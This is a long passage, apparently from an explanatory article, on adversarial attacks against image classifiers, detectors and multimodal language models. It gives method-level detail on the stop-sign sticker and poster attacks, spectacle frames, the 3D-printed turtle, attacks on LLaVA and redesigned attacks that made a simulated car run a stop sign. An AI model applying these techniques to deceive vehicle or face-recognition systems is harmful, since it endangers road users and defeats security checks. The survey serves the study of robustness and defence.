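S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images with the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With the seven PGD steps used for CIFAR-10, each adjustment takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

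Adjusting the weights for one altered image may not lower the worst-case loss, since a different change may be the worst one afterwards. Danskin's theorem implies that it does lower it if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

Training against PGD also requires a large enough network. Small networks trained this way gave the same label to every image, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate. On MNIST, a larger network correctly labelled 98.8 per cent of ordinary digits and 89.3 per cent of digits altered by the strongest attack, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

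CIFAR-10 was harder. At 8/255, the defended network still labelled 56.1 per cent of test images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven-step PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty-step PGD. These percentages are its robust accuracy under each attack. It labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

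These figures also show how much the result depends on the attack. If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the network. PGD can find changes that fool the network but can't rule out others, so 45.8 per cent is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, and a better attack could lower that figure.

### Why so many defences failed

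Defensive distillation seemed to solve the problem with much less computation. Its designers trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's confidences instead of plain labels. During training, they divided the raw scores by a constant before softmax, which made the confidences less extreme. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent.

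The second network does not divide its raw scores this way after training, so they are very large, which can make the gradient round to zero. With two labels, if the right one leads by five points, the slope of the loss with respect to that lead is 0.0067. If the scores are a hundred times larger, the slope is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a standard 32-bit number stores as zero. An attack that relies on the slope then has no direction to follow, although adversarial examples may be as close to the original image as before. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the scores back down and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of digits, altering 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average.

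Researchers call this problem gradient masking. *REGroup* (2020) lists three forms, in which the gradient is close to zero, missing or hidden by random noise. An attacker who knows about the defence can often get around it by rescaling the scores, averaging over many random draws, or using transfer or query attacks. An attack designed for a particular defence in this way is called adaptive. Many defences looked strong because their designers had tested them only against attacks that the defences happened to disrupt. Detectors of adversarial examples had similar trouble, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Carlini and Wagner's attack got past ten of them.

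Gradient masking can be hard to spot. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a denoising network in front. They kept an accuracy of about 80 to 90 per cent under standard PGD, but an attacker could still break them completely. Every part of the denoiser had a well-defined gradient, so the usual signs of masking were absent.

Standard attack suites made such overestimates less common. AutoAttack combines four attacks, some white-box and some black-box, and needs no tuning, so a defence's designers can't weaken it by choosing poor settings. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the best-known leaderboard, reports that almost all the robust accuracies were lower when researchers reran published evaluations with AutoAttack. The leaderboard fixes the attack limit for each image dataset and excludes some kinds of model that AutoAttack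 can't measure reliably, such as those with zero gradients.

AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* cites earlier work that found several models where this had happened. For this reason, the organisers of RobustBench accept results from adaptive attacks, and want to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

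### The current leaderboards

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each of two collections.

| Images | Limit per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best classifier with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

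Models have become substantially more robust since 2017, when accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8 per cent under a weaker attack than AutoAttack. But AutoAttack still makes the best model misclassify about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images it would otherwise get right, using changes that are hard to see. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the leaderboard omits some strong results. One is a billion-parameter network, trained adversarially on about a billion images, that has reached 71.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

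The last column overstates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary classifiers also have different designs. Bunzel therefore compared each of the 30 ImageNet models with an ordinarily trained network of the same design, and the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. For CIFAR-10 the average gap was 7.6 points, although many of those comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. A company that rarely faces attackers may reasonably decide not to give up that much accuracy.

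More training data can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with training a classifier to be robust. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used up to 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, along with internal features from the image generator, and raised both ordinary and robust accuracy.

Each leaderboard figure applies to one kind of limit on how an attacker can change an image. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several kinds of limit and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between kinds. A model that withstands slight changes to every pixel may do much worse when the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. None of these scores covers the crops and borders that real attackers use.

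The 2014 attack still works on undefended classifiers. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that an undefended network's loss rises quickly along the gradient and stays high, so an attack that follows the gradient will find an adversarial example. Newer designs are still vulnerable, but to different degrees. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), a vision transformer kept 48.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, while ShuffleNet, an older type of network, kept 6.1 per cent under the same limit. More recent experiments mostly use attacks with repeated steps, which are at least as damaging, so there is less direct evidence of how well a single step works on the newest classifiers.

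### Models that take images and text

Many current systems answer questions about images instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. They typically have an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which writes the answer. The gradient of the answer's loss passes back through both parts to the pixels, so PGD works much as it does on a classifier, except that the attacker can target a whole sentence instead of a label.

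Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. They also built versions of the model with an encoder adversarially trained on a very large set of images and captions. The table gives average results under their strongest untargeted attack, with a limit of 8/255. The caption score measures how well the model's captions match human ones and can exceed 100.

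| Version of LLaVA | Caption score, ordinary images | Caption score, under attack | Correct answers, ordinary images | Correct answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust encoder, then adversarial training of the rest | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

When the attackers chose a caption in advance, they got the ordinary version to produce it nearly every time, though they tested only 25 images and allowed 10,000 steps for each attack. Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. With an ordinary encoder, adversarial training of the rest of the model reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent and left accuracy under attack at zero.

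Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image before the model processed it. This made the ordinary version about as resistant as the robust ones, even against an attacker who averaged over many noise samples. They do not claim that it would stop an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the defence, and the history of gradient masking justifies that caution.

Other tests have also found open models vulnerable. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that undefended LLaVA-1.5 scored an average of 1.0 across two captioning and two question-answering tasks, with a limit of only 4/255. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that PGD also lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama lost less accuracy than a larger LLaVA-1.5, but started from a lower level.

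These are small or fairly old models with public weights. The weights of leading commercial models are usually secret, so an outside attacker has to rely on transfer or queries. None of these experiments measured how well either works on a commercial model, so the near-zero scores for LLaVA don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

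## The stop sign with stickers: how the physical attack was built and tested

Most of the attacks described so far change the pixel values that a model receives. An attacker who could change those values in a car's system would hardly need an adversarial example, because they could feed the car any image they liked. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign usually doesn't have that access, so they have to alter the sign itself.

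Several things can damage a perturbation on a sign before it reaches a classifier. A printer cannot produce every colour and shifts many of those it can. Distance and viewing angle shrink and slant the pattern, and both change as the car moves. The light changes with the weather and the time of day. A camera may not register a difference of one or two brightness levels, and resizing the picture to fit the classifier blends neighbouring pixels. The attacker also cannot alter the background, whereas the fast gradient sign method spreads its changes over the whole image, including whatever is behind the sign.

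*Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) measured the printing problem for attacks on face-recognition networks. When Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues could alter any pixel of a face in a digital file, every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, more than thirteen times the change they needed to preserve.

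### Photographs of printed pages

Kurakin and colleagues showed that some perturbations still fool a classifier after the altered images are printed and photographed. Among altered images that had fooled the classifier, they measured the share that it labeled correctly after this process, which they called the "destruction rate". The table gives their results for changes of up to 16 levels, with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack.

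| Attack | Accuracy on the altered files | Accuracy on photographs of the printouts | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attacks rank in the opposite order of effectiveness when the images are printed and photographed. Photographing a printout lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attack, and the classifier got between 71 and 80 per cent of the unaltered printouts right. Compared with unaltered printouts from the same experiment, the fast method lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, while the least-likely-label attack, which was almost perfect on the digital files, lowered it by 11.

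Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values. The destruction rate for the least-likely-label attack supports this, because it rose to 87.5 per cent when they kept only images that the classifier had mislabelled with at least 0.8 confidence before printing.

They also applied simpler transformations to the files to see which ones undid the adversarial examples. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5 per cent of the examples from the first two attacks and less than 20 per cent from the third. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80 or 90 per cent of those made with repeated steps.

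*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and found that printing destroyed the perturbations from both the fast method and PGD, so the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. The attacks worked, often reducing accuracy to zero, when they computed the loss from the classifier's response to the physical version of the image. The resulting images were poor at fooling the classifier as digital files. The test used only six images, too few to explain why so many of Kurakin's had survived without this change, but it suggests that an attacker should design for the printer and camera from the start.

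### Spectacle frames and a turtle

Sharif and colleagues did this for faces. They made large changes to a pair of spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5 per cent of the picture, rather than faint changes to the whole face. Their program used gradient descent to search for one colour pattern for the frames that worked across 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer. At each step it shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, since real spectacles slip. It also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly.

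A further penalty kept the colours printable. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the photographed colours to a set of 30 that their printer could produce. A pixel's non-printability score is the product of its distances from all of these colours, and the pattern's score is the sum over its pixels. Suppose a printer could produce only three greys, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel at 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0, and a pixel at 0.7 would score 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Matching any one printable colour makes a pixel's score zero, so the penalty pushes each pixel towards a printable colour but doesn't specify which one.

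Three of the researchers then wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print, in photographs given to networks trained to recognise the researchers' faces. When they tried only to avoid recognition, they succeeded in at least 80 per cent of the photographs. Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable. One researcher passed as the actor John Malkovich in every photograph, but another passed as Colin Powell in only 16 per cent. They took the photographs in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions, so the conditions were closer to those at an office door than on a road.

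A solid object is harder because the camera can see it from any side. At about the same time as the stop-sign work, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general method called expectation over transformation. The attacker lists the things that might happen to the image on its way to the classifier, such as rotation, dimming or a colour error, and draws random combinations of them. The program then looks for the altered image x′ that does best on average:

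maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is one random combination of transformations, E is the average over these combinations, and P(y* | t(x′)) is the classifier's confidence in the target label y* after the transformation. The second part penalises visible change, measured as the distance d between the altered and original images after the transformation, in a colour space designed to match human perception. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty.

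The logarithm penalizes patterns that fail badly from some views. A pattern that gets a confidence of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side has an average logarithm of −2.31. A pattern that gets 0.6 from both has an average of −0.51, so the search ranks it higher.

For a 3D object, x is the coloured surface and t is a rendering of the object in some pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient passes back through the rendering to the surface. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at each step. For the objects they meant to print, they varied the simulated light from half to twice the normal level and added random colour errors, the latter because their 3D printer was inaccurate in ways that varied between prints.

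They printed a turtle and a baseball, picked a wrong label for each at random, and photographed each object 100 times while walking around it. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and the correct label in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 31 and the correct label in 10. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

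Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target, "rifle". The turtle's next most common labels were "revolver" and "holster". The pattern therefore raised the scores of both "rifle" and things that resemble a rifle or appear with one.

Making a perturbation more reliable also makes it more visible. Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbation has to be larger to work across a wider range of transformations, and some of their objects have noticeable markings. A vehicle approaching a stop sign produces a wide range of views, and the sign has little detail to hide a perturbation in.

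### Designing the stickers

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) set out to meet those conditions in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. Other researchers had recently printed road signs with invisible perturbations on A4 paper, found that they did not work, and concluded that adversarial examples were ineffective in the physical world. Evtimov and colleagues instead allowed visible changes, as long as people would ignore them.

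Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, looks for the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + (1/k) Σ J(f(xᵢ + M·δ), y*)

M is the mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M deletes any change outside the permitted area. The mask covers the whole octagon for a printed poster, but only the area under the stickers for a sticker attack.

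The first term penalises large changes, and λ again sets how much that matters. NPS is the non-printability score from the spectacle frames.

The last term is the attack. It averages the loss J over k pictures of the sign, each with the same change added, and compares the output of the classifier f with the target label y* instead of the true one. A low average loss means that the classifier gives "Speed Limit 45" a high probability across the whole set. For the posters, Evtimov and colleagues used 34 photographs of a sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The 2018 version of their paper adds synthetic views, made by cropping, brightening and distorting photographs, and moves the perturbation with the sign in each one.

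Athalye and colleagues objected to the 2017 version because photographing an object many times for each attack may be expensive or infeasible. But a flat sign is easy to photograph repeatedly, and real photographs capture the effects of the actual camera and light, including any that the attacker would have forgotten to simulate.

The choice of mask mattered a great deal. Evtimov and colleagues first shaped the stickers as the words "LOVE" and "HATE", to look like graffiti, but had no reason to think that those parts of the sign influenced the classifier. They then ran the search in two passes to find the parts that did. In the first pass, the mask covered the whole sign and the first term penalised the sum of the absolute changes, so the changes gathered in several small regions. The researchers drew rectangles over those regions and used them as the mask for the second pass, which penalised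 the Euclidean size of the change instead and computed the colours.

For their first classifier, the search produced a handful of solid black and white rectangles. Because they covered so little area, the search pushed their pixels about as far as they could go, to black or white.

The team made some adjustments by eye. White stickers on ordinary paper came out too dark on camera, so they switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. In pictures taken from far away or at a steep angle, resizing blended the stickers into their surroundings, so the team cut the stickers larger than the program had specified. They credit these adjustments for their reported success rates, which therefore apply to an attacker who can photograph a sign, see what goes wrong and try again.

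### The two classifiers

Evtimov and colleagues could not find a public classifier for US road signs, so they trained one. They used 4,083 pictures of the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of US road-sign pictures, and resized each picture to 32 by 32 pixels. The network, LISA-CNN, has three convolutional layers (which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image) and a final layer that scores the labels. Without any attack, it labelled 91 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

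The second classifier used a published network design and a larger German collection with 43 labels. The team had no German stop signs to photograph, so they replaced those in the collection with the American ones from LISA. This classifier was right on 95.7 per cent of its test pictures.

Both networks are small by the standards of 2017, and neither came from a car. They were useful for the experiment because the researchers knew every weight and could check that the networks classified the unaltered stop sign correctly. LISA-CNN did so in every baseline photograph, with an average confidence of 96.8 per cent.

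### Fifteen photographs of each sign

In the first test, the team took one photograph with a fixed camera at each of 15 combinations of distance and angle. They used five angles at 5 feet (from head-on to 60 degrees), three at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and only the head-on view at 25, 30 and 40 feet. They counted a success only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label and had labelled the unaltered sign correctly from the same position.

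The table groups the settings by distance. The posters were full-size printed signs laid over real ones, and the team attached the stickers to a real stop sign.

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Target label | 5 feet | 10 feet | 15 to 40 feet | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, faded-looking poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Right-turn sign, poster with altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 73.33% |
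| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 66.67% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | German signs | Speed Limit 80 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 80% |

The 66.67 per cent success rate for the graffiti stickers is 10 photographs out of 15, so one photograph would change it by almost seven points. All five failures were in photographs taken from less than 15 feet away. At 5 feet and head-on, the classifier still chose "Stop", with a confidence of 0.40 against 0.27 for "Speed Limit 45". It also chose "Stop" at two other angles from 5 feet, and at 10 feet from 30 degrees. In the fifth failure it answered "Yield", which is wrong but was not what the attacker wanted.

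The failures at close range matter little to the attacker, since a car 5 feet from a stop sign has nearly passed it. Evtimov and colleagues put the minimum stopping distance at about 5 feet for a car travelling at 10 miles per hour and about 45 feet at 30 miles per hour, so even the 40-foot photograph was taken too close for a car at 30 miles per hour to stop in time. Eight of the 15 settings are at 5 or 10 feet, so the overall percentages give most weight to the distances that matter least on a road.

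The two results of 100 per cent count only which label ranked first, and the poster's result is the stronger one. With the poster, "Speed Limit 45" had an average confidence of about 0.81. With the abstract stickers it averaged 0.62 and never exceeded 0.79, and at 5 feet from 45 degrees it had only 0.37, against 0.31 for "Stop". Sharif and colleagues point out that operators of face recognition often ignore any answer below a minimum confidence, and they used 0.85 for one of their networks. That threshold would have rejected all 15 of the abstract-sticker results on LISA-CNN, though it would also have left the system with no reading of the sign. It would have been much less effective against the attack on the second classifier, which gave "Speed Limit 80" a confidence above 0.85 in 10 of the 12 successes.

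### A slow drive past the sign

For the second test, the team fixed a phone to a car and filmed the sign while driving straight toward it from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour. A team member held the sign in a mostly empty parking lot. They made two recordings for each attack and classified every tenth frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Frames with the target label | Share |
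|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 37 of 37 | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 28 of 33 | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 28 of 32 | 87.5% |

The team did not report a drive past the graffiti stickers. They found that the car was less than about 5 feet from the sign in the frames where the abstract stickers failed, which they again regard as too late for the car to react.

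This test covers the longer distances that the photographs leave out, and a car's system would see a similar sequence of views. But 33 frames from two recordings are much weaker evidence than 33 separate drives, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture in the same light. Evtimov and colleagues did not vary the lighting systematically in either test, and made sure nothing blocked the view of the sign.

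### What people were meant to see

The stickers had to make the classifier give the wrong label without making people walking or driving past suspicious. Evtimov and colleagues reasoned that people are used to defaced signs, so a visible change that looks like vandalism can arouse less suspicion than its size would suggest. They describe the stickers as designed to "hide in the human psyche". The poster relies instead on looking like a faded sign.

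The attack was not tested on people. The paper says it is reasonable to assume that a casual observer would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism, and leaves user studies to future work. Even if that assumption is right, the observer still sees a stop sign and is mistaken only about why someone put stickers on it, while the classifier mislabels the sign.

The paper does not mark this difference when it says that the attack can "fool the classifier into believing" that a stop sign is a speed limit sign. Tech Policy Lab's *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), a summary for general readers from a University of Washington lab involved in the work, is more careful in places. It puts quotation marks around "brains", and around "knew" when describing the classifier.

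### What the attacker needs

Evtimov and colleagues assume a white-box attacker. They justify this with the security engineering rule that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how the system works. The rule is sensible for designing defences, but success rates measured under this assumption are a poor guide to what an outsider with printed stickers could do to a car whose software is secret. The 2017 paper leaves open whether the stickers would transfer to another classifier.

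There was already some evidence that attackers could fool a secret model. Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, using only the names and scores it returned. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries depending on the pair of faces. But they had trained the service to tell only ten people apart, and they added the spectacle frames to digital pictures without printing them.

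Later researchers have tested transfer on printed signs. Evtimov and colleagues published their code and both classifiers, which became standard test models, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023). *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used the classifier for German signs to design patches along the edge of a sign, then photographed printed versions from several distances and angles and tested the photographs on four classifiers. It reports that the attack remained viable under these conditions. The test favoured the attacker, because the researchers printed only the examples that had transferred best in digital form. The printed signs were also only A4-sized.

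Cropping is a more basic limitation. In the 2017 tests, someone cut the sign out of each photograph by hand, so it filled the frame much as it did in the pictures used to design the stickers. The 2018 version of the paper reports tests in which the team cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view. The abstract stickers then produced the target label 70 per cent of the time on LISA-CNN, down from 100 per cent, and 60 per cent of the time on the second classifier, down from 80 per cent.

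No one crops images for a car, so its software must first find the sign in the scene, typically with an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) examined this problem within months, using data the stop-sign team had shared. By the end of the year, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues had designed new stickers to attack detectors, which they described in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017).

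## Does a misread sign mislead a vehicle?

Finding the sign is the first of several steps between a car's camera and its brakes. In a typical driving system, a detector searches each camera frame and draws a labelled box around every object it finds. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the system doesn't lose a sign when the detector misses it once. A planner then chooses a speed, sometimes using a map or other sensors, and a controller works the accelerator and brakes. If the system only assists a driver, the driver should be watching the road too.

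A mistake at one stage may or may not carry through to the next. Researchers first argued about the detector, and only later tested how the detector's mistakes affect the rest of the car.

### Do the stickers fool a detector?

The argument began just before the sticker results appeared, when Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) predicted in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car would defeat printed adversarial examples because its distance from them keeps changing. They altered pictures of stop signs to attack YOLO, a widely used detector, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65 per cent of the unaltered prints and 29 per cent of those altered with repeated gradient steps. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28 and 27 per cent, so the attack had almost no effect.

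This is weaker evidence than it looks, because YOLO already missed most of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres. One of Lu and colleagues' other attacks also became stronger with distance. They used the fast gradient sign method on a sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO, which detected 47 per cent of them at 0.5 metres but only 7 per cent at 1.5 metres (against 67 and 30 per cent for unaltered prints). They attribute this to the attack's coarser pattern, which shows up better from far away. They did not design any of their attacks to work at several distances, but Athalye and colleagues and the stop-sign team then set out to do so.

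When the sticker results came out, the same four researchers ran the stop-sign team's pictures and videos through two detectors, YOLO and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN. They report in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They give no counts, saying the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

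Their main explanation is that a detector's boxes rarely fit exactly. A common test accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A box of the right size can therefore be off to one side by a third of the sign's width and still pass. A pattern tuned to neatly cropped signs would land in a different part of the box each time. The attacked classifiers also received only 32 by 32 pixels, while each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 by 64 and on the sign's surroundings. The four claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

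### Signs designed for detectors

Three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, did so themselves within months in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They took frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs and searched for one pattern that would lower Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score in all of them. A tiny change was enough for a single picture, but a pattern that worked across the videos had to be conspicuous.

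They printed three such patterns and drove past them, with a smaller ordinary stop sign nearby for comparison. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the most extreme pattern in 78 of 209 frames and the ordinary sign in 151 of 205. It detected the signs with the two milder patterns about as often as the ordinary sign. Patterns confined to one region of the sign, as stickers are, worked only occasionally even in digital tests.

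Shrinking a picture to half its resolution and enlarging it again undid all ten of Lu and colleagues' single-picture attacks. It did not weaken the extreme printed pattern, which Faster R-CNN detected in 72 frames with the resizing and 78 without it. The researchers suspect that faint perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, while conspicuous ones work through the network's ordinary recognition of patterns.

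The stop-sign team published its own answer in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which describes an attack on the detector YOLO v2. YOLO v2 divides a picture into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, so the sign could be detected in any of 1,805 boxes. The team therefore replaced the loss in its earlier method with the highest stop-sign probability in any box. If that probability falls below the detection threshold, the sign disappears from the output. The first patterns failed when the sign moved within the picture, so the team placed and rotated the sign at random during the search.

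The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. The team designed the patterns on YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the patterns transfer to another detector.

| Setting | YOLO v2, poster | YOLO v2, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

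These recordings began 30 feet from the sign. The team had earlier estimated that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 45 feet to stop, so at that speed every frame came too late for the car to stop before the sign.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, tested a longer approach. Their attack targets all of Faster R-CNN's candidate boxes at once and changes only the red part of the sign, so people can still read the lettering. They drove at 5 to 15 miles per hour from about 200 feet away towards an altered sign and a real one, placed side by side. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It labelled the altered sign "person", their target label, in 190 of 405 frames, found nothing there in 214 and detected a stop sign in one.

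This showed that a physical sign could fool a standard detector, but left open how well the same sign would fool other detectors. In the 15 indoor test photographs of the "person" sign, one alternative detector found a stop sign in only one photograph, while another found it in all 15.

The detectors in these tests were also general-purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* points out that stop signs were the only traffic signs they could detect, so no attack could make them output "Speed Limit 45". An attacker could only make them miss the sign or label it as something else, such as a person or a vase. Chen and colleagues doubted that a real car would use such a detector, since a car has little need to detect sports balls.

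### A strip of tape on a speed limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, reports tests of a commercial Mobileye camera system in two 2016 Tesla models. McAfee's researchers designed stickers to fool their own classifier and put them on a 35-mile-per-hour sign, which the Tesla then displayed as 85. The car still displayed 85 after they had removed all but a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

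The cruise control could take its speed from the sign reading, so the wrong reading made the car start to accelerate towards 85 before the driver braked. This happened only with the first version of that cruise control, when the driver double-tapped a lever. In very limited testing, McAfee found no such misreading in a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera. The researchers had switched from stop signs to speed limit signs because cars at the time did not brake for stop signs on their own.

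In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, Beene (2020) reports Mobileye's reply that the tape could fool human drivers too. That is plausible, because a longer middle bar makes a 3 look more like an 8. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, but it does not say which number they read. Mobileye also said that the system was meant to assist a driver, and that autonomous cars would check their cameras against other data, such as maps.

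### A simulated drive to the stop line

A car will fail to stop only if it misses the sign for long enough and at the right distance. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this by combining real footage with a simulator. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from a road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often a detector found each sign. The simulator then randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates. The rest of the simulated car consisted of a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers.

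They tested five combinations of published attacks and detectors, with ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The car stopped for the sign every time. They then redesigned the attacks, and many of the new versions made the car run the sign. The table shows Jia and colleagues' 2022 attack on YOLO v5 before and after the redesign.

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Original attack, sign detected | Redesigned attack, sign detected |
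|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25 to 30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20 to 25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15 to 20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| **Car fails to stop at 35 mph** | **0%** | **0%** | **100%** |

At 35 miles per hour the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The original attack hides the sign when the car is well over 30 metres away, but the detector recovers before the car has to brake. With Apollo's settings, the tracker registers an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. Between 20 and 25 metres, the detector misses the sign in 11.8 per cent of frames under the original attack, so the chance that it misses all six frames in a given run is about 3 in a million, compared with about 66 per cent under the redesigned attack.

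Wang and colleagues made two changes in the redesign. First, they trained the attacks on signs of different sizes in the proportions that a moving car's camera would record, whereas earlier attacks had used each size equally often. A car approaching at 25 miles per hour takes 1.8 seconds to get from 40 metres to 20, but only 0.9 seconds from 20 to 10, and the sign's width in the image doubles each time. The camera therefore records many more frames of small signs than of large ones, in proportion to 1/s² for a width of s pixels. Second, they left out distances at which a detection could no longer affect whether the car stopped in time. With both changes, the car failed to stop in 40 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the six reported combinations of attack, detector and speed. In the sixth, the attack on YOLO v5 at 25 miles per hour, the car stopped every time. Also making the pattern smoother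 raised the failure rate in that case to 10 per cent.

The zeros for the original attacks depend on the car's settings. A car that brakes more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour, and the original attack works well at that range. The car ran the sign in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another driving system. The simulator also treats each frame as independent. Real neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the next, and long stretches of missed detections should be more common than in the simulation. The result also does not extend to every object. A published T-shirt pattern meant to hide pedestrians led to collisions in about 47 per cent of runs without any redesign.

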